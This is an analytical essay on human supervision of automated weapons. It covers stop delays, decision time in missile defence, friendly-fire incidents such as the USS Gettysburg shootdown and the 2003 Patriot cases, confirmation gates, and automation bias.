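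Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots each fly 12 simulated dogfights with round-trip delays between zero and 1.25 seconds. He scored their final positions from -1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind and pointing at it). A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and by 0.47 in those that began at low speed. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

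That breaking point is close to the 1.57 seconds in the example above, but this is probably a coincidence, because an aircraft takes time to respond to its controls even without a link delay, and pilots change how strongly they correct. Some of Thirtyacre's pilots still did well at the longest delay, though he had deliberately given them a better aircraft than their opponent's.

The equation is useful for aiming and remote steering, where someone makes repeated corrections. It doesn't describe a single command to stop. A late stop means more rounds are fired, but it doesn't cause swings, because no further correction follows. Correcting more gently can steady the aim, though it doesn't make a gun stop sooner. Thirtyacre suggests automating the drone's airspeed control and showing the pilot a predicted picture, which would keep the fastest corrections on board. This is a good reason to let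 a machine steer, but not to let it decide whether to keep firing.

### How much time a person has

In defence, delay can also use up the time a person needs to make a decision before firing. Suppose a ship first sees a missile at 25 kilometres and has to hit it by the time it is 5 kilometres away. The computer needs 5 seconds to track it, and the interceptor needs 6.25 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, an average of 800 metres a second. The time left for a person is:

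t = (25,000 - 5,000)/v - 5 - 6.25

At 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile covers the 20 kilometres in 29.4 seconds, which leaves the person about 18 seconds. At 250 metres a second it takes 80 seconds, which leaves about 69. These distances and times are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on them. A low-flying missile may stay hidden below the horizon until it is close, and if the ship first saw the faster one at 15 kilometres, the person would have only 3.5 seconds.

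Commanders in the Red Sea described taking 9 to 15 seconds to authorise fire at an incoming missile. At that rate, one person could judge one or perhaps two fast missiles separately in 18 seconds, or four to seven slower ones in the longer time they allow. A larger raid would require several people, a single approval for the whole group or an automatic mode.

The crew has far less time if it wants to keep a second shot in reserve. Suppose the ship fires, spends 3 seconds assessing the result and, if the first interceptor fails, still has to hit the missile before it comes within 5 kilometres. The first interceptor then has to meet the fast missile at about 11 kilometres, after a 14-second flight. After tracking, this leaves a person about 1 second to authorise the first shot, compared with about 57 seconds against the slower missile. The ship could instead fire two interceptors at once, or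 a person could approve both shots in advance, but then nobody would make a fresh decision between the shots.

The time available also changes how people behave. Liang and colleagues report that drivers react faster when they have less time but perform worse, partly because they overreact. More time generally helps up to a point, but drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a margin. The same approach would suit weapons better than a fixed number of seconds, since a tired operator with eight tracks needs longer than a rested one with a single track.

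A system can leave a person formally responsible without giving them enough time to act. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that warned the driver 0.47 and 0.56 seconds before the car left the lane, but drivers need about 2.72 seconds on average to react.

### Scharre's argument about damage before control returns

Scharre based his 2016 argument about the risk of autonomous weapons on this kind of delay. He defined a system's damage potential as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it. That damage depends on how hazardous the weapon is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon engages, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. The overrun formula covers delay, speed and ammunition, but it gives the same result whether 300 rounds fall into empty sea or hit a harbour.

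To isolate the effect of human approval, Scharre imagined two radar-hunting drones with the same sensor and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. One waits for a person to approve each target before it fires a missile, so if the first missile hits the wrong thing, the person can refuse the next. The other attacks without approval, and might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and repeat the mistake until it runs out of missiles. Scharre concluded that a weapon that doesn't wait for approval can inherently do more damage.

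The overrun formula suggests that requiring approval usually limits the overrun more than supervision does, though not always. Approval limits the damage to one authorised step, so it helps only if that step is smaller than the rT rounds that a supervised weapon fires before it stops. For a gun firing 75 rounds a second with a 4-second delay, approval for every 100 rounds would cut the overrun from 300 rounds to at most 100. For a launcher that fires once every 10 seconds, a supervisor who acts within 4 seconds can usually stop it before the next shot, so requiring approval gains little. If one approval covers a whole raid, it may not limit the overrun at all. The benefit is greatest for fast weapons, which are often the ones a ship most needs to fire without waiting.

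Scharre also relies on people being able to recognise a failure and regain control, but his own examples from Apollo 13 and Three Mile Island suggest that they may be slow to do so with complicated machines. He accepts that people in the loop did not prevent US Patriot batteries from shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but argues that they stopped the errors from spreading into mass fratricide. That is plausible, but the two shootings were nine days apart, so people had days to react rather than seconds. The case is therefore stronger evidence for having someone who can take a system out of service than for a supervisor's ability to interrupt a mistaken burst.

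He adds that identical systems can repeat the same mistake, because a software flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. People are more varied, so he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake. In his clearest example of a shared flaw, eight F-22 fighters all suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment.

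How many weapons a shared flaw affects depends on what triggers it. Every F-22 on the flight crossed the International Date Line, but a fault that appears only under unusual radar interference may affect just one battery. Scharre thinks the cause of the second Patriot shooting was too rare to recur, whereas the conditions behind the first could have come up again. Crews who train together, trust the same computer and see the same wrong label on a shared track may also all make the same error, so putting a person beside each weapon doesn't guarantee independent judgements. One advantage of identical software is that engineers who find a flaw can correct every copy.

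A shared flaw can make many weapons fail at once, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, one fails every ten days on average, and operators can deal with each failure as it comes. If a shared flaw causes every failure, all 100 fail on the same day, about once every three years on average. The stop commands then have to reach 100 weapons at once, and an enemy might mistake the failure for a deliberate attack.

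Risk depends on how often a weapon fails as well as on its damage potential, and Scharre concedes that an automatic weapon may fail less often than one that depends on a person. If a person's errors happen ten times as often but do a fifth of the damage each time, the automatic weapon does half as much harm on average. Scharre puts more weight on the worst case, since a hundred mistaken attacks in one afternoon could start a war that a hundred mistakes over several years would not. This priority is reasonable for weapons on patrol during a crisis. It is less convincing for a gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles, because damage potential includes only the harm from firing at the wrong thing, not the harm from failing to fire.

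Low failure rates are also hard to confirm in advance. The 2003 invasion of Iraq involved 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, so by an official estimate the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one in a million would look excellent in any practical test, but it would produce an average of two errors in two million observations.

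## Incidents in which weapons kept firing or were stopped too late

In the best-documented recent case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American fighter over the Red Sea, narrowly missed a second and came close to firing at a third. The ship's captain decided to fire, and the published accounts mention no automatic mode. The case is therefore mainly evidence of how well people can halt a mistaken engagement when they, rather than a computer, decide on each shot. Automatic guns and missile batteries have also hit the wrong things, usually with less time for anyone to intervene.

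### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, a US official said the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, so the crew faced a real missile threat.

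The ship's several means of recognising a friendly jet were all impaired. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had failed intermittently during the deployment. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and did not restore it until shortly before firing. A Hawkeye radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

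A new shift had also taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members didn't know IFF was malfunctioning. A missing reply is almost no evidence when IFF is broken, but a crew that thinks the system works would see it as a reason to believe the aircraft is hostile. Observers on the ship also thought every friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times, and the crew had tagged the two jets "unknown". Someone then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

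The Gettysburg fired its first missile at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, early morning in the Red Sea, at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected and both survived, one with minor injuries. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024) cites a source quoted by Fox News who said they ejected about three seconds before the missile hit.

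Ninety-two seconds later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18, according to WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster in Virginia. The second jet's crew had just seen the first jet explode. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg was about to fire at a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort", and the ship held its fire.

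### The five minutes without an order

The strike group's staff first saw a sign of trouble at 11:25, when the group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement, or order the ship to break it off, hold fire or cease fire, for almost five minutes after the first report.

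If the logged times are right, the staff had at least half a minute to order a stop between the lawyer noticing the blue tracks and the second launch. The lawyer noticed the tracks at 11:25:59 at the latest. The log places both launches between 11:25:00 and 11:26:59, and they were 92 seconds apart, so the second came at 11:26:32 or later.

Half a minute was enough time to order a halt, since commanders in the same campaign authorised shots in half that time or less. It was still not long, because the staff first had to believe that one of their own ships was shooting at their own aircraft, and then get an order to the ship. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation nonetheless found that the admiral commanding the group should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

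The rest of the five minutes did no further harm only because the Gettysburg's crew stopped firing on its own. Had the crew kept firing one missile every 92 seconds until an order arrived five minutes later, it would have fired three more after the first, instead of one. Someone close enough to see the mistake and be heard shouted "abort", and this worked faster than the chain of command.

Most of the delay came from noticing and deciding, but communication was also bad. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. The published accounts don't establish how much of the communication failure was due to radio problems and how much to people not acting on messages they received.

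The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, but failed to provide what the Navy calls forceful backup, which here meant challenging a decision they had reason to doubt. This second finding is fair to the group as a whole but harder to apply to any one person, because the information was scattered. A lawyer on the staff saw the blue tracks, the pilots knew who they were, and the captain had what the investigators called "low situational awareness".

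The people involved had little practice at putting those pieces together. In the 45 days before the shooting, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the rest of the group. Its crew had missed the planning for that day's attack, and some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology.

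The captain was blamed, but the fault in the technology also affected other ships. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem extended beyond cruisers, and another said the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting the Aegis combat system's deficiencies. A better-rested crew might have caught the wrong label anyway, but the technology had helped produce it.

The second shot probably wasn't an automated continuation of the first. Business Insider quotes the investigation as saying that "the decisions to shoot were wrong", and the plural implies that a person decided each time. But the second decision wasn't useful as fresh confirmation, because it relied on the same false picture as the first. The first jet had been destroyed by then, which could have corrected that picture, but a crew expecting cruise missiles may have seen a successful interception.

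### Whether anyone could have aborted the missiles

Reports disagree about what happened to the second missile. Summarizing the investigation, AP writes that the ship "stopped the second missile shortly before impact", and The Washington Times says that the missile deactivated. The aircrew gave a less definite account, in which the missile's motor burned out and it missed and fell into the sea. Fox News had reported within days of the incident that the Navy was examining whether the missile's guidance had been shut off.

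A missile like this burns its fuel early in the flight and can keep steering as it coasts, so the aircrew would have seen a burned-out motor whether or not anybody had sent a command. The distance is more informative. An F/A-18F is about 60 feet long, so one or two lengths is 60 to 120 feet, which fits the 100 feet that the Fox source gave. Anti-aircraft missiles normally carry a fuse that sets them off when they pass near a target, so the fact that this one did not explode until it reached the water is some evidence that the ship had shut it down, though a faulty fuse or a late turn by the pilot could also explain it.

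The Navy's ships can abort at least some missiles in flight. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* describes a 2017 test of the SM-3, a related missile that intercepts ballistic missiles in space. A sailor wrongly marked the target as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself. The Gettysburg fired the SM-2, so the test doesn't prove that its crew had the same option. But the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms has long distinguished "cease fire", which lets missiles already in flight continue, from "hold fire", which requires crews to stop them if technically possible. This distinction implies that at least some air defence missiles can be stopped in flight.

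The Gettysburg's crew could probably have aborted the missiles, and may well have aborted the second. If AP is right, somebody on board recognised the mistake and acted on it while the missile was in the air. The first jet was about 10 miles out, and a missile averaging 800 metres a second would cover that in about 20 seconds. The second jet was a few miles farther back, which would have given the crew perhaps half a minute.

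That is enough time for someone who already suspects an error, but far too little to persuade someone who doesn't. No published account describes an attempt to abort the first missile, and an attempt would have been surprising. The crew thought they were shooting at a cruise missile and nothing had yet happened to change their minds, which is why an in-flight abort helps most with the second mistake.

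### Three accidents with Phalanx guns

The Phalanx accidents are older and less well documented publicly, but they are closer to the problem of a weapon that fires again by itself. In October 1989 the amphibious ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the US east coast and hit it. The gun then reportedly engaged the drone again as it fell towards the sea, and some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer.

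If that account is right, this is the simplest form of automated continuation. The crew had authorised fire at a correctly identified drone, and the gun was still firing at it. But the line of fire had changed, because the gun's aim followed the falling drone down towards the surface, where the other ships were. A supervisor could hardly have helped, because even at its lower rate of fire the gun would have fired another 135 rounds before someone as fast as the average driver in the takeover studies reacted. Blocking the gun from firing towards the Iwo Jima would have protected that ship without anyone having to notice the danger.

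In February 1991, Iraqi forces fired anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri and the nearby frigate USS Jarrett in the Persian Gulf. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that give a missile's radar a false target. The Jarrett's Phalanx, in an automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Unlike the El Paso's gun, the Jarrett's picked the wrong target from the start. The ships were also under a real attack, so switching the gun to manual would have carried a risk that it didn't carry in an exercise. The burst ended before anybody could have assessed it, and its brevity probably limited the damage more than the crew did. The accident shows most clearly that one ship's defence can set off another's, which neither crew would discover by testing only its own equipment.

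In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific while an American A-6 attack aircraft towed the target on a long cable. The gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the officer in charge had given the order to fire too early, while the A-6 was still within range.

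The Yuugiri's gun worked as designed, engaging whatever it could detect, but the officer enabled it too early. The crew could have waited a few more seconds at no risk to the ship, which makes this the easiest of the three accidents to prevent. A rule against enabling the gun until the aircraft was out of range would have been enough, without a faster stop command.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

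During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both of its crew died. The Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no reply, and fired.

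The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. That is a long time in air defence, and several times what the commanders in the Red Sea said they needed, but the crew had almost no way to check the computer's classification. The battery had poor contact with other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The board also criticised the computer's criteria for classifying anti-radar missiles, which were broad enough to include an aircraft coming in to land.

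A person had time to approve the engagement and did so, but the approval added little because the person was looking at the same evidence as the computer, which had already interpreted it.

The following day, an American F-16's instruments showed that a Patriot radar had locked on to it, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had no way to send the battery a stop command, and although destroying its radar was effective, nobody would want to rely on that as a procedure.

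The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A Patriot system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was in an automatic mode and fired once the launchers were available.

If that is what happened, nobody decided to shoot at the moment of firing. The authorised step was the earlier choice of an automatic mode, and making the launchers ready removed the last thing preventing the system from firing. The officer presumably believed that the system would wait for another human decision, a small misunderstanding that would have been harmless in the system's other mode.

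The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported three main problems in 2005. IFF had performed very poorly, and the board noted that training exercises had already shown this problem. Air defence units had too little shared knowledge of what was in the sky, so a single battery could be very isolated. The system's operating methods were also largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this would suit a defence against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq launched few missiles while thousands of friendly aircraft crossed the same airspace. The board recommended giving operators more control.

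Its reasoning is persuasive, but the Tornado case shows a limit to the remedy. More human control would probably have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, because the operators might never have deliberately ordered the shot. It would have done less for the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down already had control and used it. They needed a working IFF and communications. Twenty-one years later, the Gettysburg had far better communications and a larger team, but it still shot at friendly aircraft after failures of IFF and information sharing.

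### The gun at Lohatla

The deadliest accident, whose cause is also the most disputed, happened on 12 October 2007 during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. A twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its intended arc while firing and hit soldiers along the line of guns beside it, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen.

Early press reports blamed the gun's computer and described the gun firing until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. The South African military's inquiry instead blamed an undetected mechanical failure, in which a small pin sheared and let the gun move when it should have been locked. In accounts that follow this explanation, the gun fired a burst of only 15 to 20 rounds.

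Whether an emergency switch could have helped depends on which version is correct. The gun's two barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second. If it fired 500 rounds, the firing lasted about 27 seconds, and a working switch within reach could have saved lives. If it fired 20, the firing lasted little more than a second, and only a physical block on the barrels' movement, or keeping people out of the area, would have made a difference.

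The official explanation deserves more weight, since the investigators could examine the gun and the early reports appeared before anyone had. But it comes from the organisation that owned and maintained the weapon, and a sheared pin is compatible with other faults. Either way, Lohatla is poor evidence about machines that select the wrong target, though writers on autonomous weapons sometimes use it that way, because no one has shown that the gun selected anything. It is better evidence that a weapon's mechanical parts belong to the system that has to stop it, since a command to cease fire is little use if the gun has already turned towards the people giving it.

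### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 is a useful contrast, because a person may have shot down all three. US Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that all six crew members had survived. Press reports have since blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. That claim remains unconfirmed, so the details can't support strong conclusions.

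If the reports are right, one pilot fired on three friendly aircraft in succession. Each shot would have needed a new human decision. Scharre expects that requirement to keep an error from spreading, but this one spread anyway, because a pilot convinced that the first aircraft is hostile has good reason to think the same of the next two. The Gettysburg's captain made a similar mistake with two jets, and nearly with a third.

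The case weakens any argument that counts friendly fire by automatic weapons and assumes that people would have done better. A human shooter still differs from a gun on automatic. A pilot, for example, carries only a few missiles and may hear a radio call or recognize an aircraft's tail.

### The cases by cause

| Case | Machine error | Human delay | Failed channel | Wrong identification | Deaths |
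|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Gun reportedly re-engaged a falling drone | No time to react | None reported | No | 1 |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Gun fired at chaff | No time to react | None reported | Chaff taken for a missile | 0 |
| Yuugiri, 1996 | Gun locked on to the towing aircraft | No; order to fire came too early | None reported | Aircraft taken for its target | 0 |
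| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Computer classed the jet as a missile | No; crew had about a minute | Battery had poor contact with others | Jet taken for an anti-radar missile | 2 |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | System displayed a false missile | Not the main cause | Order to prepare reportedly led to firing | Jet hit in place of a false track | 1 |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Mechanical failure, according to the inquiry | Disputed | Press reported a failed shutdown | No | 9 |
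| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data link faults | Almost five minutes without an order | Calls ignored or unheard | Jets taken for cruise missiles | 0 |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | None confirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Jets taken for hostile aircraft | 0 |

Wrong identification appears in six of the eight rows, and a late stop command clearly matters in only one. None of the 13 deaths can be confidently traced to a slow supervisor. In most of these accidents, the first burst or missile did the damage. Better information beforehand, or a gun that could not point at its neighbours, might have prevented it.

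Stopping can still be important. People mostly used these weapons in short engagements with few targets. If a weapon searched for hours or worked through a long list of targets, even a late stop could prevent many more attacks. Almost all the cases also involve air defence, so they provide little evidence about drones or loitering munitions hunting on land, where the wrong target may have no radio and there may be nobody to report the mistake.

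Eight cases are enough to disprove a manufacturer's claim that a particular failure can't happen. Determining how often it happens, or whether automatic modes are more dangerous than manual ones, would also require knowing how many hours each kind of weapon was switched on near friendly forces and how many mistakes it made without hitting anyone.

Mistakes without casualties are easy to miss. Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that was shot down. Fox News reported a second jet two days later, and a third became public with the investigation almost a year afterwards. In February 2024 a German warship also misidentified an American aircraft, an MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, and fired at it. According to Business Insider, the missiles failed to reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

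The table also omits successful defences, which have been much more common. By the time of the Gettysburg shooting, the Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times in a little over a year. The Phalanx interception that saved USS Gravely was one of the successes. The Defense Science Board criticised the Patriot's automation, but it found in the same report that the system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. A count of accidents leaves out the people in those areas who would have died if the batteries had waited.

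## Confirmation gates and the person who confirms

A confirmation gate is a point that a weapon cannot pass until a person says yes. Designers can put one before the first shot, between shots, or before the weapon moves to a new target. A veto window instead gives the person a fixed time to say no, and the weapon proceeds if they don't. The two can produce identical results when an alert operator answers quickly, but if the operator doesn't answer, a weapon waiting at a gate holds its fire and one with a veto window fires.

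### What silence means

The engineers Sheridan and Verplank put the two arrangements at adjacent levels of a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, uses a later version. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is a gate. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

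The step from 5 to 6 reverses the effect of a failure to answer, so that the weapon fires instead of holding fire. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who needs 12 seconds to recognise a friendly jet would be two seconds too late to veto the shot, whereas the same delay at a confirmation gate would have prevented it. If the object is a missile, that delay at a gate could make the battery miss its chance to intercept.

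Engineers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared them in a 2002 experiment in which 12 people each supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. Some participants had a computer aid that was always right, and others had one that was right 95 percent of the time. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control. The result supports using gates, but the sample was small, and supervising four drones is a light load compared with responding to a missile raid.

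### What one yes covers

Deciding how much one approval covers is mostly a matter of time. Suppose 20 missiles approach a ship, and an officer needs 9 to 15 seconds for each decision, as commanders in the Red Sea said they did. Approving each target separately takes 3 to 5 minutes. If every missile needs two interceptors and the officer approves each shot, it takes 6 to 10 minutes. One approval for the whole salvo takes as little as 9 seconds, though an officer who examined all 20 tracks would need longer. A destroyer had only one or two minutes to respond to a ballistic missile from Yemen, so an officer working alone could not have approved each target or shot separately in a raid of that size.

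Approval can also cover an area or a period, such as anything that flies out of one sector in the next ten minutes. The officer can then consider whether airliners use that airspace at that time, but cannot consider any particular object. A mistaken approval applies to everything it covers, not just to a single shot that would waste one missile or hit one wrong target.

A gate is most useful when new information has arrived, for example after the system has assessed a shot or when it proposes a different target. Smaller steps aren't always better, even when there is time for them. The Gettysburg's captain apparently decided on each jet separately, without learning anything in between. Asking for approval every 100 rounds during one burst limits the overrun but gives the operator almost nothing new to judge.

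### How long a yes stays valid

A person who confirms an engagement relies on facts that go out of date at different speeds. An object that climbs out of Yemen like a ballistic missile will still be a ballistic missile when the interceptor meets it, so the approval can last for the whole flight. But if an officer approves a strike because nobody is near the target, that may stay true for only a few seconds.

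Suppose the officer sees a clear margin of d metres around the area the explosion would affect, and the fastest thing that might enter it moves at v metres a second. The officer's judgement that the area is clear then holds for d/v seconds from when the sensor took the picture. If the picture was 4 seconds old when the officer answered and the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, the judgement has to hold for 24 seconds. In that time, a car at 15 metres a second covers 360 metres, and a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 36. If the margin is smaller than the distance the fastest of them could cover, somebody has to keep watching and be able to divert the missile, or the commander has to accept the risk.

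A time limit on an approval is only a rough substitute for detecting changes in the situation. Designers can also list changes that cancel the approval and require a person to confirm again. Obvious examples are the radar losing the track or merging it with another, the target turning away, a friendly identification signal arriving, and a vehicle entering the danger area. A sensible rule is to let the computer cancel a person's approval by itself but never renew it.

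Cancelling approval can also cause problems, because radar tracks can drop out and return. If a track drops out every 30 seconds and each dropout cancels the approval, the operator will get repeated prompts about the same missile and may learn to press yes without looking. The computer also can't react to changes that its sensors don't detect. Harpy's seeker, for instance, wouldn't cancel an attack if people gathered around the antenna. Designers can make approval expire after a set time, which protects against some of these undetected changes.

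### What the operator sees

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to Cummings, investigators found nothing wrong with the ship's hardware or software, but the display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. During combat, controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the rate in their heads or on scratch pads. They believed the airliner was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing away.

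Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the Vincennes as an example of a crew that rejected a correct identification by the Aegis system. The two accounts are compatible, since a computer can hold the right information in a form that people can't use in time. The case also complicates the idea that people at a gate only prevent shots, because a crew that can overrule the computer can do so in order to fire.

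A gate can present evidence or a recommendation. A screen that shows "hostile" with a prompt to confirm firing encourages the operator to agree, while one that shows height, speed and the state of the identification equipment leaves more of the judgement to the operator. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than pilots without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. The researchers therefore recommended displays that only present information, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

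CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to over-reliance on automation even among highly trained users such as pilots. The display should at least indicate when its evidence is poor. The Gettysburg's new watch didn't know that the ship's identification system had been malfunctioning. They might have learned this from a screen that distinguished "no reply" from "no reply, equipment unreliable".

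### How much error a person removes

Let e be the machine's error rate, meaning the share of its requests to fire that are wrong, and let m be the chance that the person misses such an error. The error that remains after the gate is:

r = e × m

If the machine is wrong in 1 percent of its requests to fire, 100 out of every 10,000 requests are wrong. A person who misses one error in ten would let 10 wrong shots through (0.1 percent of requests), while one who misses seven in ten would let 70 through (0.7 percent).

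The chance m applies only to cases in which the machine is wrong, and these may be unusually hard for people too. A person who is right 90 percent of the time overall may still miss most of the machine's errors if both rely on the same radar picture. In the Patriot crew's encounter with the British Tornado, a person was at the confirmation gate but did not stop the machine's error.

People also refuse requests that are right. If w is the chance of this, the gate wrongly withholds fire in (1 - e) × w of all requests. With a w of 5 percent, that is 495 out of 10,000. An approval that comes too late counts as a refusal when a missile is on its way. Let H be the harm from one wrong shot and D the harm from one shot wrongly withheld. The gate reduces total harm if:

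e(1 - m)H > (1 - e)wD

With the careful operator, the gate prevents 90 wrong shots and blocks 495 right ones, so it is worth having only if a wrong shot is more than 5.5 times as harmful as withholding a right one. With the careless operator, the ratio rises to 16.5. The gate would easily be justified on a drone hunting supply trucks, since a truck that escapes can be attacked the next day, whereas killing a family by mistake is irreversible. It may well not be justified on a ship under missile attack, where withholding a single shot could lead to hundreds of deaths.

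Adding a second person to confirm shots helps less than it seems to. The careful operator misses 10 errors. If the second person independently misses one in ten of these, one remains, but if both look at the same screen and the second misses seven in ten, seven remain. Requiring two approvals also nearly doubles the number of correct shots withheld, from 495 to about 965, if each person refuses independently.

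Shared responsibility may also make both people less careful. Cummings cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they do it in a group, and suggests designing systems that need as few people as possible for a decision. In a flight simulator experiment she describes, people who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors caused by automation and performed better overall. One officer who has to explain each approval might therefore be safer than two who rely on each other. A second person helps most when they have different evidence, like the lawyer on the carrier group's staff who noticed blue tracks on what the Gettysburg had labelled a cruise missile.

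### How often people miss the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it. Cummings and Guerlain tested for it while designing controls for a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. They gave 64 students about 90 minutes of training and a printed table of missiles and targets, then asked them to choose a missile for a new target. In one trial, the computer used symbols to rank three possible missiles by how well they suited the target. The other trial had no symbols. Half the students had intelligence that the computer hadn't taken into account, which made its top choice wrong.

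Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < .001), but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. They gave significantly fewer correct answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). Whether the ranking was right or wrong made no difference to how long they took, so timing their decisions couldn't have identified the bad ones. The researchers dropped the ranking from the next version, in which the computer would find every missile that could reach the target and leave the choice to the operator.

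That was a reasonable precaution, but the experiment is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, because the students with wrong advice also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider and may have faced a harder problem. Cummings and Guerlain accept that the accuracy result doesn't establish cause and effect. They also tested the choice of missile rather than the decision to attack. A laboratory experiment that Cummings describes had a more dramatic result, with 39 of 40 people following incorrect automated recommendations that they could have checked.

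Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person judged ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was wrong about half the time, and the person could keep or change their own. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of adopting the AI's wrong answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

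These figures understate m, the miss rate at the gate. They count people who changed their answer to the AI's wrong one, but omit those who were already wrong and found that the AI agreed with them, who would also say yes at a gate. In untimed practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. If they did as well in the test, the miss rate would be about 31 percent for the cadets and 66 percent for the public. With a machine error rate of 1 percent, the error rate after the gate would then be about 0.3 percent with a cadet and 0.7 percent with a member of the public, whereas the uncorrected figure for cadets gives about 0.08 percent. These estimates are rough, but they show that resisting bad advice isn't enough if the person can't do the task well alone.

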